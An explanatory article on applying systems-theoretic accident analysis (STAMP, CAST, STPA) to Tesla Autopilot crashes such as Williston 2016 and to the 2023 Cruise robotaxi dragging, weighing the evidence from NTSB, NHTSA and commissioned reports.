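# Systems-theoretic analyses of Tesla Autopilot and robotaxi crashes

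## How systems theory explains an accident, and the terms of automated driving

Systems-theoretic accident analysis explains a crash as a failure of control across a whole system, rather than the fault of one broken part or one careless person. The system includes the car and its driver, the company that wrote the software, and the public bodies that oversee them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the underlying model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and described it in detail in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. Crashes and other incidents have made the model relevant to cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and Teslas have crashed while using it, as in the fatal collision near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Robotaxis carry passengers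 with no driver aboard. In the most notable robotaxi incident, in October 2023, a car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Few STAMP studies of these crashes have been published. Most of the evidence comes from investigators who did not use the method, so an analyst who wants a STAMP account usually has to map their findings onto the model afterwards. The analyst takes the facts from the investigation but supplies the causal interpretation.

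### A single control loop

Adaptive cruise control, a simple form of driving automation, has all the parts of the model. The driver sets a speed, a front radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and software accelerates or brakes the car to hold the set speed on a clear road and a safe gap in traffic. In STAMP's terms, the software is the controller, and its signals to the engine and brakes are control actions. The moving car, with its changing gap to the vehicle ahead, is the controlled process. Readings from the radar, speed sensors and brake sensors are feedback.

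The controller uses that feedback to update its process model, which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes as the controller's internal beliefs. The word "beliefs" is literal for a human driver but figurative for software, whose process model is a set of stored variables that may or may not match conditions on the road.

Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015), in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, analysed this loop in detail. The loss they wanted to prevent was a collision with the vehicle in front while cruise control was active. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, and they named two: the software does not keep a safe distance, or the car accelerates when the vehicle ahead is already too close. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, here that the car must keep a safe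 distance.

Whether a signal to accelerate is safe depends on the gap to the vehicle ahead, the speed, the brake pedal and the software's mode. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues reduced the 72 combinations of these variables to 12 by requiring only that every pair of values appear at least once, and then to six by removing cases that the system's own rules exclude. One of the remaining hazardous cases was acceleration when the gap was too short, the car was already above its set speed and nobody was pressing the brake.

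### How the loop fails with no broken part

One of the safety requirements in that paper is that the software accelerates once the target vehicle has left the lane. If the car in front swerves into the next lane to avoid a stationary fire engine, the radar correctly reports that the target has gone. Many automotive radar systems filter out stationary objects so that bridges and road signs do not trigger the brakes. With such a radar, the software's process model shows a clear lane, and the car accelerates towards the fire engine even though every component has met its specification.

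Checking the software against its requirements would not catch this, because the flaw lies in the requirement. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues ran a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model for a violation, and it found none. They give the reason themselves: they had built the model from the same requirements. They also generated 197 distinct test cases, which covered every requirement. Yet one of the formulas they give reads, in simplified form:

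G (speed < set speed ∧ gap > safe gap ∧ mode = cruise ∧ brake not pressed → accelerate)

G means "at every moment". The formula is presented as the formal version of a written requirement that forbids acceleration in a certain situation. But it requires acceleration under certain conditions and never forbids it, so software could satisfy the formula and still accelerate when the gap was too short.

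The fire engine is an invented case, but engineers have lost real machines in the same way. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded, and the jolt made the sensors in the footpads signal a touchdown. The computer then shut off the descent engines, as its specification required, and the craft hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. Leveson and Thomas add that engineers expected the false signal, but that nobody had put it into the software requirements.

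Thomas borrows a test for such cases from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to determine the state of that process, and a model of it. The cruise control in the example had a suitable goal and working brakes, but it had no usable feedback about stationary objects, so its model was wrong.

### From the loop to the whole system

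A control structure is a diagram that arranges loops of this kind by authority, with the highest at the top. Control actions go down and feedback goes up. The cruise control commands the brakes, the driver switches the cruise control on and off, the manufacturer supplies the software and instructions, and a regulator sets rules for the manufacturer. A line in the diagram shows only that a channel exists, and Leveson and Thomas warn against taking it to mean obedience. A driver may ignore the manual, and a company may send its regulator a late or incomplete report.

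The analyst then looks for four kinds of unsafe control actions. The driving examples below do not describe particular crashes.

| How the action is unsafe | By the cruise-control software | By the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld when safety requires it | Sends no braking signal as the car closes on a stopped vehicle | Does not steer as the car drifts towards a barrier |
| Given when it creates a hazard | Accelerates when the gap is already too short | Switches the automation on where its designers did not mean it to work |
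| Given too early, too late or out of order | Brakes only when there is no longer room to stop | Takes over an instant before impact |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Releases the brakes while the vehicle ahead is still slowing | Keeps a foot on the accelerator after the traffic ahead has stopped |

Leveson and Thomas hold that these four kinds are the only ones possible. Braking at the right moment but too weakly belongs in the second row, because braking at that strength is itself hazardous. The last row applies only to actions that have a duration.

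They also require an unsafe control action to name the true state of the world ("accelerates when the gap is too short"), not the controller's mistaken belief about it ("accelerates because the lane appears clear"). The mistaken belief is a cause, and the analyst looks for causes separately. Otherwise, an analyst can easily write down an explanation before establishing what happened.

### The five steps of CAST

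CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident that has already happened. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies every step of CAST to a healthcare case. A health system had used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care, and the model systematically gave Black patients lower risk scores.

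1. Assemble basic information. The analyst fixes the boundary of the system, names the loss, the hazard and the safety constraint, and lists the events without blame. Walsh and Schulker's hazard was that high-risk patients did not get into the programme. Their list of events included the developers' decision to predict future insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need.
2. Model the control structure that was supposed to prevent the hazard. Theirs contained administrators, machine-learning engineers, the algorithm, doctors and patients. The algorithm had a good deal of authority: it enrolled everyone above the 97th percentile automatically.
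3. Analyse each controller's part in the loss. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what to record: the controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context that explains them, and the flaws in its process model. The administrators, for instance, had approved a model whose workings they could not inspect and whose results nobody reported back to them.
4. Find flaws in the structure as a whole. These cut across the controllers and include poor communication, commercial pressure, safety culture and changes over time. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on how the model performed once in use.
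5. Create an improvement programme. Walsh and Schulker recommended that the model predict something closer to health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and that the health system publish the pattern of its decisions. A full programme also makes somebody responsible for each change and checks later whether it worked.

Walsh and Schulker doubted that handing the decision back to the doctors, the obvious remedy in that case, would work, because doctors might trust the algorithm too much or share its bias. The same doubt applies to any car whose safety depends on a person watching a machine. In their wider count of 100 AI incidents, a common cause of injury and property damage was failure to keep a minimum separation, the same hazard that cruise control is meant to prevent.

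### How CAST differs from STPA and from a root-cause search

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same model to a design before any accident. Analysts define the losses to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to each action. They look for every way a loss could occur, whereas analysts using CAST reconstruct how a particular loss happened.

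*Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, Joel Parker Henderson's summary of Leveson's handbook on the method, gives three explanations to check when a company has done an STPA and then has a crash. The analysts may have missed the scenario, they may have found it but no one put an effective control in place, or the system and its surroundings may have changed since the analysis. The third deserves particular attention in cars whose software changes after sale.

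Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older techniques found, and more. That may be right, but they developed the method, and they cite presentations at their own workshops as evidence.

A search for a root cause stops at one factor that seems to account for the loss, often a human error. CAST treats the error as something to explain. If a driver was not watching the road, the analyst asks what the driver understood the car to be doing, what feedback the car gave, and why the manufacturer and the regulator considered that feedback enough. Henderson suggests treating phrases such as "should have" as a sign of hindsight bias. He also concedes that a single cause is attractive because it makes a response easier to devise. CAST produces a longer list of factors, and none of its five steps ranks them by how much they contributed.

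The method still requires judgement, because the analyst decides where the system ends and whom to count as a controller. Leveson presented her model as a route to a "less subjective understanding of why accidents occur", but two competent analysts could still model the same crash differently. A reader should therefore look first at where the analyst drew the system's boundary.

### The terms of automated driving

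The usual terms come from ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is equivalent to SAE J3016. It sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), two of which matter most for these crashes.

At Level 2 the automation steers and controls speed, and the human driver must supervise throughout. The taxonomy's name for this is "partial driving automation", but regulators and the press generally call it driver assistance. At Level 4 the automation does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures, so no human driver has to stand ready. One example in the taxonomy is a feature that works only within a geofenced city centre.

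A level describes the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does, so a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. This is a reasonable way to sort products, but it doesn't show whether people can and do perform that role, which is the most important question after a Level 2 crash.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the automation. Driver monitoring is how a Level 2 car senses whether the driver is supervising, either from the turning force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel or through a camera aimed at the face. If the driver seems inattentive, the car issues alerts and may eventually lock the driver out of the feature. An over-the-air update is new software that the manufacturer sends to cars remotely. In STAMP terms, it can change a controller across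 an entire fleet within days.

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) notes that the J3016 definition sets no criteria for when a given stop is acceptable. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed distinguishing the condition expected of a car from the one it can reach given its constraints at the time. Stopping in a live traffic lane and pulling over to the kerb can both qualify, and which carries less risk depends on what is around or under the car.

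AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, defines remote assistance as guidance or recommendations that remote staff give the vehicle without directly controlling it. In remote driving, the remote person steers and brakes. A remote assistant is therefore a controller of the driving software rather than of the steering and brakes, and their process model depends on what the car transmits.

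Four public bodies stand above the companies in the American control structure, and their powers differ a good deal.

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can set federal safety standards for vehicles, demand crash reports and order the recall of a defective vehicle, but it does not approve models before sale and cannot license a taxi service.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate a crash, subpoena evidence and publish a probable cause with recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them.
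- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can grant, restrict, suspend or revoke the permits that companies need to test or deploy autonomous vehicles on the state's roads, but it cannot order a federal safety recall, and a Level 2 car needs no such permit.
- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) can allow, limit or suspend a company's carriage of passengers in autonomous vehicles, but it cannot give those vehicles permission to be on the road, which is for the DMV.

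## Choosing the evidence: which analyses and investigation records exist

An analyst of a Tesla or Cruise crash can draw on three groups of documents. The first is a few studies that use STAMP or one of its procedures. The second is studies that analyse crashes with a different systems or human-factors method. The third is investigations that a public body carried out or a company commissioned, and these supply nearly all the facts.

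### Studies that use STAMP, CAST or STPA

A search of theses, journals and workshop programmes found one STAMP-based analysis of an Autopilot crash and none of the Cruise dragging. The analysis, in Stéphanie Alvarez's thesis *Safety benefit assessment, vehicle trial safety and crash analysis of automated driving*, covers the Tesla crash of May 2016 near Williston and uses the information then available. Alvarez thought that existing road-safety methods might not cope with the new interactions that automation brings, so she combined CAST with elements of established crash-analysis methods and some guidance of her own, and called the result CASCAD. She analysed the crash to illustrate CASCAD, so the thesis is more useful as a guide to adapting CAST for roads than as a source of facts about the crash.

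The search found no full, stand-alone CAST of either kind of crash. The October 2023 to January 2026 entries in MIT's list of STAMP publications include CASTs of a laboratory-testing error, suicides and substance abuse during a warship's overhaul, and a hypothetical helicopter accident, but none of a Tesla or Cruise crash. The contents of EuroSTAMP's 2024 workshop include one talk on applying STPA to automated driving, but no CAST of a road crash. A CAST of a Tesla or robotaxi crash may still exist, since a manufacturer could run one and keep it private. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) is the nearest published precedent. It applies CAST and seven other methods to the 2018 Uber collision with a pedestrian in Arizona.

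STPA studies of automated driving look for hazards before any crash. One thesis, *STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems*, linked its causal factors into a network and calculated each factor's "betweenness", a measure of how often it lies on paths between the others. Poor road maintenance planning by the road authority scored highest. The score depends on which links the analyst drew, and it cannot show that maintenance mattered in any particular crash.

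In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The NTSB found that his injuries were more severe because the crash attenuator, the cushion in front of the barrier, was already damaged. The highway patrol had not reported the damage, and the state transport department had systemic problems in repairing such equipment on time. An analyst can use the STPA study to decide what to look for in a crash like this, but needs the investigation to establish what happened.

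Walsh and Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, analyzed a broader set of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near harms from deployed AI systems. They concentrated on tangible harm and near misses, and sorted the cases into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Injury and property damage occurred mainly with AI systems that move, and were commonly caused by too little separation. Loss of freedom or income came mainly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, where the usual hazards were imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit.

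The coding supports "the car does not keep a safe distance" as a starting hazard for a crash analysis. It gives no crash rate, because an incident database does not count trips without incidents. The category is also coarse. It fits the Tesla that drove into a lorry's trailer near Williston, but it fits the Cruise dragging less well, because the car had already hit the pedestrian when it began to move again. That case needs a second hazard, such as "the car moves while a person is underneath it". The wording of this second hazard is a reconstruction and does not appear in Walsh and Schulker's work.

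### Studies that use other methods

The 2019 review *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* lists STAMP as one of four systems methods in wide use since 2000. Another is AcciMap, which charts the factors behind an accident by level, from government down to the people and equipment at the scene, and links them with arrows. Most of the studies in the review added something to their main method, as Alvarez did with CAST.

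*Learning lessons for automated vehicle design* (Read, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) used AcciMap to analyse accidents involving automation in several transport domains, including rail and shipping, and compared them to find lessons for car design. Such comparisons give road analysts access to better records. Stanton notes that Britain had standing accident-investigation branches for air, sea and rail, but none for roads. *What is going on?*, a companion study of aviation by Read, O'Brien and colleagues, suggested that automation would be safer if its design better helped crews understand their situation and make decisions.

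That conclusion suggests asking what the design of a Level 2 car did to keep the driver informed. The conclusion does not transfer directly, because an airline pilot has professional training and usually a colleague in the next seat. The charts also need translating, because an arrow in an AcciMap means that one factor contributed to another, whereas a line in a control structure represents a command or feedback. An analyst who copies the arrows as lines may draw channels that never existed.

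*One of the First Fatalities of a Self-Driving Car* (Ergin, 2022) applies two root-cause techniques to the Williston crash, Five Whys for human error and Barrier Analysis for the equipment. In Five Whys, the analyst asks why an event happened, then why that cause arose, and so on. In Barrier Analysis, the analyst examines the safeguards that should have prevented the harm.

The Tesla's cruise control was set to 119 kilometres an hour on a road with a limit of 105, and investigators found no sign that the driver had braked or steered away. A visibility study indicated that he had about 7.25 seconds to react. Ergin inferred that he was distracted and named human error as the central cause. The paper also discusses over-reliance on the automation and the limits of the car's collision warning and automatic braking.

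All of Ergin's facts about the crash come from a single document, NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), which a contractor wrote after inspecting the car, the trailer and the site. Such an inspection reveals much more about sight lines and skid marks than about why the manufacturer designed the system as it did. The NTSB, investigating the same crash, also examined the operational design domains of Level 2 systems and the indirect measures that cars use to judge whether a driver is engaged, both of which involve decisions by the manufacturer and the regulator. Ergin's conclusion that the driver was the central cause therefore stems partly from the choice of evidence and partly from the method.

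Commentaries on an investigation also cannot independently confirm the facts they take from it. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, by Smyth, Ulahannan and colleagues, discusses the NTSB's Mountain View findings from a human-factors standpoint. It may improve an analyst's explanation of the driver's behaviour, but it does not corroborate any NTSB facts it relies on.

### What official investigations contain

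An NTSB docket is the public file for an investigation. It typically holds factual reports by specialist investigators, vehicle data, interview transcripts, photographs and submissions from the companies involved. The final report adds the analysis, the probable cause and the recommendations. A CAST analyst has to explain why each controller's decision seemed reasonable at the time. The docket is often more useful for this than the probable cause, which is a single paragraph and omits most of that information.

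The NTSB attributed the Mountain View crash to factors at several levels of the system: Autopilot's steering, the driver's distraction and overreliance, and the car's ineffective monitoring of his engagement. It also reviewed its investigations of three other Autopilot crashes to look for common problems. The NTSB did not present these findings as a control structure, so any control structure built from them is an analyst's reconstruction.

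The NTSB lets companies with relevant expertise join an investigation as "parties". Parties help establish the facts and agree not to release investigative information without the NTSB's approval. On 12 April 2018 the NTSB sent Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, a letter removing the company as a party to the Mountain View inquiry. The NTSB said it did this because Tesla had published investigative information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

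The removal ended Tesla's formal role in the fact-finding, a role that lets a manufacturer explain its design to investigators as they work. Investigators still had performance data downloaded from the car, and the NTSB's account relies on it. Tesla's public statements from that period are best read as the position of a company with a stake in the outcome, and the dispute is not evidence of why the car left its lane.

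Investigators can depend on a manufacturer for data even when relations are good. The NHTSA report on Williston, parts of which Ergin reproduces, states that the standard tool for reading crash recorders did not support the Tesla. A Tesla representative had removed the car's data logs before the investigation team learned of the crash, and the investigator later worked from a translated copy. An analyst who cites a speed or an Autopilot setting from such a record should say how the investigator obtained it.

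### The two reports that Cruise commissioned

Much of the public detail about the Cruise dragging comes from two reports that the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators, other officials and the media, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC in January 2024. A CPUC judge had already ordered the company to submit the Quinn Emanuel report with a settlement motion that month, though in its covering letter Cruise said its board had decided to release the reports in the interest of transparency.

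Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and two holding companies, one of them belonging to General Motors (GM), Cruise's parent. Cruise engaged the firm on 25 October 2023, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but they did not interview the regulators who said that Cruise had withheld facts. A forensic review could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

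Despite these limits, the report's harsh criticism of Cruise's leadership is fairly credible where Cruise's own messages support it, because Cruise was the client. The finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead needs more caution, because it rests mainly on employees' recollections and company documents, without the other side's account of the meetings.

Exponent also relied on information from Cruise, and states that it cannot guarantee that the material was accurate or complete. Its engineers inspected the car, studied its recorded data frame by frame, questioned Cruise's staff and reviewed Cruise's own root-cause analysis. Cruise later pointed out that Exponent's causal factors were consistent with that analysis, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two had worked from separate evidence.

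The public version of Exponent's report omits what Cruise called confidential business information. The redactions remove much of the description of how the software perceives and plans, and part of the explanation of how it rates a collision's severity. Even the titles are blacked out in two subsections of about seven pages each, one on the collision with the pedestrian and one on the car's response afterwards. Exponent's conclusions remain legible, but readers cannot check all of the reasoning behind them.

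The most serious omission is that neither report assessed how Cruise managed safety, which is central to the fourth step of CAST, the search for flaws in the structure as a whole. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise, and Exponent put Cruise's overall safety systems and culture outside its own scope. GM's role is also hard to see. Cruise waived legal privilege over its in-house lawyers' communications about the accident from the month after it happened, but not over privileged communications with GM.

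Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) is an outside analysis of the same events. It can question the two reports' interpretation but cannot add what they left out, because it relies on the information they made public.

### How a gap in the record becomes a gap in the control structure

Cruise's remote-assistance contractors were in contact with the car that night. Notes from an internal review weeks later record two of them saying that the car moved after the first impact, and one saying that they could "see and hear bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview these contractors, so this evidence is second-hand. The notes do not establish when the contractors understood what was happening or whether they could have ordered the car to stop.

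Neither firm used STAMP, so this is a reconstruction. If an analyst leaves the contractors out of the control structure for lack of evidence, the driving software will look like the only controller, and the recommendations will probably concern only software. If the analyst includes them with a "stop" command, he or she may blame them for withholding an action that they had no means of taking. By Exponent's timings, the car came to its final stop about seven seconds after it began to move again, so the delay on the video link and what the person watching could do both matter. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* adds that the car began this manoeuvre almost instantly, without giving remote staff time to assess the situation.

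The analysis should include the contractors, mark their feedback as second-hand, and leave the command to stop as an open question. Training manuals, software logs or interviews might answer that question, and the analysis should name the document or person that could settle it.

A gap in the documents doesn't show that people failed to communicate. In this case, though, Quinn Emanuel looked for communication between Cruise and these contractors and found no indication of any before that later review, although the contractors were among the first people in a position to know about the movement. The analyst can therefore treat the missing feedback from contractors to managers as a flaw in Cruise's control structure.

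## Drawing the control structure: the 2016 Williston crash

The crash near Williston, Florida, was the first widely studied death of a driver using Autopilot, and enough evidence survives to work through the first steps of CAST. Most of that evidence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The hazards, safety constraints and control structure below are reconstructed from that investigation and NHTSA's inquiries, not from Alvarez's CASCAD analysis of the same crash.

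### The events before impact

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a wide median and ordinary junctions. A truck coming the other way turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), passed underneath, lost its roof and travelled about 910 feet (277 metres) further. The car's driver died and the truck driver was unhurt. The road was dry, and the sun was high and behind the car.

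Most of the sequence of events is known from the car's data. NHTSA's crash investigation reported the changes in cruise speed, and the NTSB reported the rest.

- 3:55 p.m.: The driver leaves Cedar Key. He uses Autopilot for 37 of the next 41 minutes.
- 4:30: He slows almost to a stop in Bronson, where he joins US-27A, and switches Autopilot on again.
- About 4:31: The road becomes a divided highway. He sets the cruise speed to the limit, 65 mph (105 km/h), and raises it three times over the next three minutes.
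- 4:34:21: He makes the last of these changes, to 74 mph, and gives the car no further input.
- About 4:34:38: The car's sensors lose the last vehicle ahead.
- About 4:36:02: This is the earliest moment at which the two drivers could have seen each other over the crest of a hill.
- 4:36:13: The car hits the trailer. Neither the driver nor the software has braked.

While Autopilot was on, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in total. It showed him seven visual warnings and sounded the first chime six times, but never escalated to the second, louder chime. These hand detections are weak evidence of where he was looking. His inaction in the final seconds is better evidence that he was not watching.

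Estimates of how long the Tesla driver could see the truck before the crash vary by method. The NTSB calculated up to 10.4 seconds from the profile of the road, and NHTSA's reconstruction gave at least seven. Herrera (2018), in *Special Crash Investigations Program*, reported that when NHTSA measured sight lines with stand-in vehicles, a driver in the Tesla's position could see the whole truck from 961 feet away, or about nine seconds at 74 mph. These are times for seeing the truck, and a driver needs a little longer to realise that it is not going to yield. Even so, the NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash.

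Nobody established why the Tesla driver failed to react. Journalists reported that he was watching a film. NHTSA's investigator found a laptop and a mount for it, but no DVD player or discs, and reached no conclusion.

The truck driver refused to speak to the NTSB and gave NHTSA's investigator two different accounts. In the first, he said he did not see the Tesla. In the second, he said he stopped in the median, saw an empty road, began to turn, and then noticed the Tesla coming over the crest. He thought he had time, judging by how long earlier traffic had taken to cover the same stretch. A witness driving behind him told the NTSB that the Tesla had already come over the crest when the truck began its turn. The truck's engine computer might have helped show whether he stopped, but the truck moved the next day and some of the crash data were no longer available.

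An analyst using CAST should keep both accounts, because they point to different flaws. If the truck driver did not see the car, he lacked feedback. If he saw it and misjudged the gap, his process model was wrong, and the Tesla's speed may have contributed. By Herrera's figures, the Tesla took 6.8 seconds to get from the crest to the junction, while a car at the speed limit would take 7.7 seconds.

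### The loss, the hazards and the constraints

The loss is the death of a road user. Two hazards fit the evidence, each with its constraint.

- A vehicle enters another's path without leaving it room to stop. The constraint is that a vehicle may cross a lane only when the gap is long enough for it to clear.
- The car travels at speed while no controller, human or automatic, is able to detect crossing traffic and respond to it. The constraint is that some controller must always be watching for every kind of conflict the road can present.

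The first hazard alone describes a crash in which a truck failed to give way, and such crashes happened long before Autopilot. The second hazard involves the automation. It can last for many minutes without causing harm, so a trip that ends safely is weak evidence that the arrangement is safe. The hazards that Abdulkhaleq and colleagues used for cruise control would not have been enough here, because they concern the distance to the vehicle ahead and the truck came from the side.

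### The control structure

The table is a reconstruction. The entries on responsibilities, actions and feedback come largely from the two agencies' findings, while those on process models are mostly inferred from what each controller did.

| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and automatic-braking software | Keep lane, speed and gap; brake for vehicles ahead in the lane | Steers, accelerates, brakes, warns the driver | Camera, radar, map data, force on the steering wheel | Lane clear; road acceptable at up to 90 mph; no warning due |
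| Tesla driver | Supervise throughout and take over when needed | Sets the speed, switches Autopilot on or off, steers, brakes | View of the road, dashboard display, warnings | Autopilot can manage this road with little supervision (inferred) |
| Truck driver | Give way to oncoming traffic | Waits or turns | View of the road as far as the crest | No car coming, or enough time to cross (his accounts differ) |
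| Tesla's engineers | Design the automation, its limits and its checks on the driver | Added Autosteer by software update in October 2015; sent version 7.1 to this car in April 2016 | Data uploaded from cars; testing of likely misuse | Warnings and wheel sensing will keep drivers engaged (inferred) |
| Tesla's marketing and owner information | Tell owners what the system cannot do | The name "Autopilot", the manual, on-screen reminders | None documented | Owners will read and follow the instructions (inferred) |
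| Florida Department of Transportation | Provide a road on which drivers can see and cross safely | Built the median and turn lanes; installed no traffic signal | Crash counts, traffic volumes | Drivers are watching the road (inferred) |
| NHTSA | Set vehicle standards and find defects | Opened a defect investigation after the crash; gave no performance guidance specific to Level 2 | Tesla's report of the crash, owners' complaints, data obtained by subpoena | At Level 2 the driver is the safeguard |

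The table names the department responsible for the road because a road cannot control anything. The NTSB found that the highway's design was not a factor. The truck driver's sight distance was 1,132 feet, well above the 842 feet that design guidelines recommend for a road of that kind, and traffic at the junction was too light to justify a signal. That finding is sound if drivers are attentive, but the junction still matters in a systems account because it exposed the car to traffic that its software could not detect.

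The table also leaves out the branch that supervised the truck driver. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration oversees trucking companies, and this driver owned his company and was its only driver, so there was no manager between him and the regulator. Eleven of his 18 roadside inspections had found violations of the rules on working hours, and the company had no records of a drug-testing programme. He tested positive for cannabis after the crash, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him, and it found no evidence that he was tired. An analyst should include this branch because it shows weak supervision of a professional driver, but should not present that weakness as an established cause of the crash.

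The entries for Tesla have the least evidence behind them. Most of what investigators published about the engineers' reasoning is NHTSA's short summary of the company's answers to an order, although they could read the car's data to the tenth of a second. The marketing entry is based on the product's name and the wording of the manual.

### How the loops failed together

Each of the controllers nearest the crash took an unsafe control action or failed to take a safe one. The truck driver turned when the car was too close, and neither the software nor the Tesla driver braked. Higher in the control structure, Tesla let drivers use the automation on roads with crossing traffic, which the automation was not designed to detect. This list is also a reconstruction, and it does not explain why each of these things happened.

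The software's failure to brake is fairly well explained. Automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree that there was a target. The camera's software had been trained to recognise vehicles from images of their rear ends, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road met neither condition. NHTSA adds that such systems are deliberately made less likely to brake for unfamiliar shapes, because braking hard for a harmless object is also dangerous.

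In a blog post soon after the crash, quoted by Automotive Fleet, Tesla attributed the failure to a white trailer against a bright sky, which neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed. The NTSB instead concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and its witness said that glare was not a problem. NHTSA's track tests support the NTSB's conclusion, since neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. A better camera might be enough to prevent similar crashes if the light were to blame, but a design limit could cause the same failure at any junction in any weather.

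The driver was supposed to compensate for that limit. His dashboard showed a blue icon when Autosteer was on, along with a picture of the lanes and vehicles that the car had detected. There is no record that the car detected the truck, so the display presumably showed him a clear lane. An undetected truck and an empty road would have looked the same on the display, and he could tell them apart only by looking through the windscreen. A driver who had come to rely on the display would have had no reason to look up.

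In the thesis *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, Monkhouse (2022) develops a version of STPA for vehicles in which a driver and automation share control. Monkhouse argues that carmakers need to re-examine "controllability", which treats the driver's ability to intervene as a protection against hazards. Williston illustrates the problem. The driver had working brakes and several seconds, so he could physically have controlled the car, but his control loop had no dependable signal that he needed to.

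### Three inquiries, three boundaries

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) closed a defect investigation into whether Autopilot or the automatic braking in 43,781 Teslas might fail to work as designed. Besides running the track tests, investigators surveyed a dozen manufacturers and reviewed other Autopilot crashes. None of the manufacturers said its automatic braking was designed for crossing traffic. NHTSA identified no defect, and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed, but it added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

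NHTSA examined driver misuse as well as the machinery, because American law can treat a danger from foreseeable misuse as a defect. The agency ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. NHTSA called a distraction of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable, and judged that Tesla appeared to have dealt with the unreasonable part of the risk. The agency treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the scope of its investigation.

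The main limit on NHTSA's inquiry was the standard it used. The agency compared the braking system's performance with its intended design and with competitors' products, so a weakness shared by the whole industry would not count as a defect, however many people it might kill. This standard may be sensible for deciding whether one company must recall its cars, but it is a poor way to find out why a crash happened.

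The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, which did not require proving a defect. The design permitted the car driver's prolonged disengagement and let him use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. One of the NTSB's recommendations was that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

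NTSB member Christopher Hart added a statement that the chairman joined. Hart noted that the manual reserved Autosteer for "highways and limited-access roads", and that US-27A is arguably a highway. He doubted that many owners read manuals, and thought the name "Autopilot" might lead the public to believe they need not pay attention. Hart thus included Tesla's marketing within the system boundary, which NHTSA had not done. This was an experienced investigator's judgement, however, and no one knows how this driver understood the name.

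In *Driver error or designer error*, Banks, Plant and Stanton applied the Perceptual Cycle Model rather than STAMP or a legal test. In this psychological model, people's expectations guide what they look for and do, and what they then encounter updates their expectations. Banks and colleagues drew the cycle twice, once for what should have happened and once for what they think did happen. In the first version, the driver sees the truck, notices that the car is not responding to it, and takes over. In the second, he expects the car to handle the driving after months of reliable service, so he stops checking.

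Banks and colleagues concluded that "designer error" might describe the crash better than driver error. The phrase comes from the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, who had studied why wartime bomber pilots retracted the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The explanation is plausible and agrees with decades of research on how badly people monitor reliable machines. But Banks and colleagues say that their diagrams are subjective inferences from official reports and that nobody can validate them because the driver is dead. Their analysis also follows the driver's thinking but not any designer's, and CAST would require an explanation of the designer error too.

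### Whether the conclusions contradict each other

NHTSA found that the systems performed as designed, and the NTSB found that the design contributed to the crash. Both of these main findings can be true, as in the example of the cruise control and the fire engine.

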